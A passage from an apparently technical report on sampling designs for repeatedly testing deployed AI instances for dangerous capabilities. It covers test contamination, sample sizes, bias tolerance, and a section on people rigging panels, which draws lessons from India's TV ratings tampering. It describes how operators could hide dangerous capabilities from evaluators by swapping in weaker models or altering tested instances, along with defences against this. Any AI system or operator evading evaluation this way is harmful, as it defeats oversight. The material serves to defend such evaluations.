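This comparison estimates $c_2 - c_1$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are, as before, the shifts at an instance's first and second tests. That difference is the bias in a fixed panel's first measured change, provided that $c_1$ is the same in both rounds. Because the reserve is taking its first test, the comparison doesn't give $c_1$ separately, and $c_1$ includes any reaction to recognising a test.

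If owners have to give consent, the developer should ask all of them before it splits the groups. Otherwise the panel would contain only willing owners, while the reserve would also include unwilling ones. The developer should assign whole companies to one group or the other, because colleagues' instances can share memory. Each reserve works only once, so a panel that runs for four rounds needs three reserves, each large enough to allow for churn before it is used.

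The comparison fails if testing drives owners away. Suppose the panel and the reserve each start with 2,000 instances and normally lose 280 in a quarter, and 3% of the remaining 1,720 in each group are above the threshold. If the test also annoys 100 owners of weak instances in the panel into leaving, the panel's share above the threshold rises to about 3.2%. The tester would then report 0.2 points of contamination, although the test changed none of the remaining instances.

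The developer can check for this without running more tests by comparing the panel's departure rate with that of all the untested instances on the list. In this example, the panel's rate would be 19% instead of the normal 14%, a far larger difference than chance would explain. The tester can also divide the number of strong survivors by the number of instances originally drawn. Here the result is 2.6% in both groups, which shows that the departures caused the gap.

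### What it takes to detect contamination

The weakness of this test is its size. Suppose the share is 3.0% in the reserve and 3.5% in the panel. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false alarm rate, each group needs

$$n = \frac{0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.035 \times 0.965}{0.005^2} \times 7.85 \approx 19{,}700$$

If the shares are 2.75% and 3.25%, the tester needs about 18,300 instances in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 in each group, the tester would detect a 0.5-point effect only about one time in seven, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

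Comparing average scores requires fewer instances than comparing the share above a fixed cutoff if contamination affects most instances a little. On a bell curve, raising every score by 0.07 standard deviations could move the share above the cutoff from 3.0% to 3.5%, and detecting that shift in the average takes about 3,300 instances per group. But the average hardly changes if contamination comes from a few instances that saved a powerful script. If 0.5% of instances jump by three standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.015 standard deviations, and detecting the change would take about 70,000 instances per group.

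Deliberately repeated questions are better for finding remembered answers. In round 2, both groups get 100 tasks from round 1 and 100 new ones. If the old tasks are easier, the reserve will also score higher on them, so any extra advantage the panel has on the old tasks must come from having seen them. Comparing each instance's scores on the two sets removes most of the differences in ability. If instances solve about 60% of tasks and an instance's results on the two sets differ only by chance, about 190 instances per group are enough to detect a two-point advantage. This check would miss a saved method that helps equally with old and new tasks, as the short program for the Game of 24 did.

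A developer that can copy instances can also measure contamination by making two copies of each, giving one the round 1 test with memory switched on, and then giving both the round 2 test. Suppose the earlier test lifts 0.7% of instances above the threshold and pushes 0.2% below it. Detecting the net effect of 0.5 points then takes about 2,800 instances instead of 19,700, because the comparison is between copies of the same instance. However, the copies don't spend six months with an owner between the tests, so the experiment measures fresh contamination and doesn't show whether later use would erase or reinforce it.

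A half-rotating panel also provides a rough check for contamination without extra tests. In the earlier quarterly example with 2,000 instances, the tester can compare the roughly 860 retested instances with the roughly 860 first-timers that were already active in the previous round. The difference between these groups has a standard error of about 0.8 points in a single round, falling to about 0.3 over eight rounds if the contamination stays the same and few owners refuse a retest.

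### How much bias a panel can tolerate

The amount of contamination at which a fixed panel becomes less accurate than fresh samples depends on the sample size. If $B$ is the bias in the panel's measured change and fresh samples have none, the panel has the lower mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) as long as

$$|B| < \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fresh}} - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{panel}}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(p_{11} - p_1p_2)}{n}}$$

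This gives the earlier limit of 0.38 points with 2,000 instances per round, but only 0.12 with 20,000. More instances reduce the variance but not the average bias, so the contamination limit falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

The next table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Design | Bias | 2,000 per round | 20,000 per round |
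|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Fixed panel | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Fixed panel | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Fixed panel | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Half replaced each round, plain average | 0 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Fresh samples | 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

With a bias of 0.5 points, ten times as many tests reduce the fixed panel's error only from 0.59 to 0.51.

The half-rotating sample falls between the other two designs, and its bias cancels once its schedule is running. It outperforms a fixed panel when the bias exceeds 0.27 points with 2,000 instances, or 0.085 points with 20,000.

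The same two limits apply to any bias that does not cancel. In the earlier memory-redesign example, the rotating sample showed a false rise of 0.3 points in the next round. That is slightly over the limit for 2,000 instances, so fresh samples would have been better for that one comparison, and much better with 20,000 instances.

A tester can't easily tell whether a panel's bias is above or below the limit. Reliably detecting a bias of 0.38 points with a reserve takes about 33,600 instances in each group, or 17 times the size of the panel in question. The ratio is nearly the same for larger panels, because the limit shrinks as the panel grows.

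Nor can the tester simply subtract the estimated contamination from the panel's measured change:

$$(\hat p_{\text{panel},2} - \hat p_{\text{panel},1}) - (\hat p_{\text{panel},2} - \hat p_{\text{reserve},2}) = \hat p_{\text{reserve},2} - \hat p_{\text{panel},1}$$

The correction cancels out the panel's second test, leaving a comparison between two groups that have each taken the test once, with the same precision as two fresh samples. This removes the bias but also everything the tester gained by retesting. Using a fixed panel for live instances therefore requires some other reason to believe that contamination is small, such as a clean result on repeated questions together with a memory feature known not to save methods. Without that, a rotating sample is safer.

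### When somebody knows who is in the panel

Contamination is accidental, but people can also give panel members special treatment on purpose. A developer could run the tested instances on a more cautious version of the model or switch off their memory curation. A tenant that sells an assistant to its own clients could polish the channels it knows a tester will visit. A user could delete embarrassing notes the day before a scheduled test. They would want to raise the measured share of instances with a useful capability and lower the share with a dangerous one.

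Television ratings have had this problem for years. In India, the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), an industry body, estimates audiences from meters in a panel of homes. In April 2020, TRAI, the country's telecom and broadcasting regulator, described panel tampering as a "legacy issue" in its *Recommendations on Review of Television Audience Measurement and Rating System in India*. People in the metered homes were getting incentives to watch particular channels.

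Six months later, police in Mumbai alleged a scheme of this kind. They accused staff of Hansa Research Group, the contractor that managed the meters, of paying some homes 200 to 400 rupees a month to watch certain channels (Sodhi, *Republic TV vs Times Now*, 2022). BARC paused its weekly ratings of news channels for up to 12 weeks (Udayavani, *TRP scam*, 2020). The Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that investigates money laundering, later charged 16 people. It concluded that a limited number of homes accounted for much of the manipulation and that only a few of Hansa's 25 relationship managers in the city were involved.

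Much of the case remains disputed. The police had accused the news channel Republic TV, but the directorate found no evidence against it, according to ThePrint. The directorate did report evidence that some regional and entertainment channels had paid panel homes. A court later let the police withdraw their own case after the prosecutor said it might not lead to a conviction, according to Bar and Bench's *Mumbai Court allows Police to withdraw TRP Scam case against Arnab Goswami*. Even without a conviction, the panel was clearly vulnerable, because only about 45,000 homes, 1,800 of them in Mumbai, represented 197 million households.

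A ratings panel is easier to manipulate when the behaviour it measures is rare. Newslaundry's *TRP scam* (2020) calculated that in one week, eight metered homes accounted for all the English-language news viewing measured in Mumbai. Anyone who could influence two of them could change the ratings substantially. The same arithmetic applies to a rare AI capability. Hiding a rise from 2% to 3% would mean suppressing the capability in 20 instances in a panel of 2,000, compared with 20,000 instances in a population of 2 million.

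Secret membership wasn't a sufficient defence in India. The government's 2014 guidelines already required rating agencies to keep panel homes secret and replace a quarter of them each year, but the alleged payments came from the contractor's staff, who had to know where the meters were. An AI developer can similarly identify which live instances are being tested, because the tests run on its servers and appear in its logs. Secrecy is more useful against tenants and users, provided that the test leaves no visible chat.

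Short stays limit how long a compromised member can distort the results. TRAI recommended replacing homes more often and removing any involved in tampering. Replacing a quarter of the panel each year still keeps a home on the panel for about four years, while an instance that takes two quarterly tests could leave after three months. However, short stays also prevent the tester from following individual instances for long.

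TRAI also proposed building a much larger panel and having a computer randomly choose which homes count. The Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *TV Ratings Policy 2026* (2026) adopted a weak form of this, with 10% more metered homes than the ratings need, so a tampered home would still count about 91% of the time. Snapshots make a stronger version practical. The developer could save copies of 20,000 instances, and an outside body would then draw the 2,000 that count. To hide a one-point rise, someone would have to alter about 200 copies instead of 20, without knowing which would be drawn.

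The outside body should also check that the copies run on the same model version and instructions as the live service, since a developer could otherwise swap in a weaker model for the whole test. If the outside body keeps a reserve that the developer can't identify, special treatment of known panel members will appear as a gap between the panel and the reserve. The gap alone can't distinguish tampering from contamination, but either is a reason not to trust the panel.

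The body's independence also matters. TRAI objected that broadcasters dominated the board of BARC, which rated their channels, and recommended that at least half the members be independent. The 2026 policy adopted that figure in March, but in May the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting (2026) cut it to 33%. The policy also requires yearly independent audits. It is too early to know whether the new rules prevent tampering, because in July the ministry told BARC to stop publishing ratings until it renews its licence under them. Ratings were still suspended in late September, according to Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026). A developer that picks its own panel, tests it and publishes the results has a more direct conflict of interest than BARC did.

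### Which design to use

The choice depends on what the tester wants to know, whether snapshots are possible and how many instances leave the panel. As a rough guide, churn is low if fewer than a fifth of the instances leave between the rounds being compared, and high if about half or more do. If 5% leave each month, churn is low for quarterly comparisons and close to high for yearly ones.

Fresh samples are better for estimating the current level of capability in live testing, because every retested instance brings contamination into the estimate. With snapshots, the tester can retest half the sample and use a composite estimate, which is more precise as long as enough of the retested instances survive.

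To measure net change, a tester with snapshots can retest every surviving instance without contaminating it, but still needs to add newcomers, weighted by their share of the population. With live instances, a half-rotating sample is the best general choice. The bias takes a few rounds to cancel, so a tester with only two rounds, one before and one after an update, should normally use fresh samples.

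To measure gross change on live instances, the tester should use a short panel with an untested reserve. If the instances show any sign of remembering repeated questions, the tester should treat the number of crossings as provisional.

For an early warning, covering many different instances matters more than measuring the change precisely. Stored copies add a useful second step, because whenever the developer releases a new model, the tester can rerun the copies that were just below the threshold.

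| Purpose | Snapshots, low churn | Snapshots, high churn | Live tests, low churn | Live tests, high churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | Half replaced each round, composite estimate | Fresh sample | Fresh sample | Fresh sample |
| Net change | Retest all survivors and add newcomers | The same, but with little gain over fresh samples | Half replaced each round, plain average | Fresh samples, or half replaced with more frequent rounds |
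| Gross change | Fixed panel, several runs per instance | Larger starting panel, leavers counted separately | Short panel with an untested reserve | The same, with more frequent rounds |
| Early warning | Large fresh samples, plus reruns of copies near the threshold | The same | Large fresh samples | Large fresh samples |
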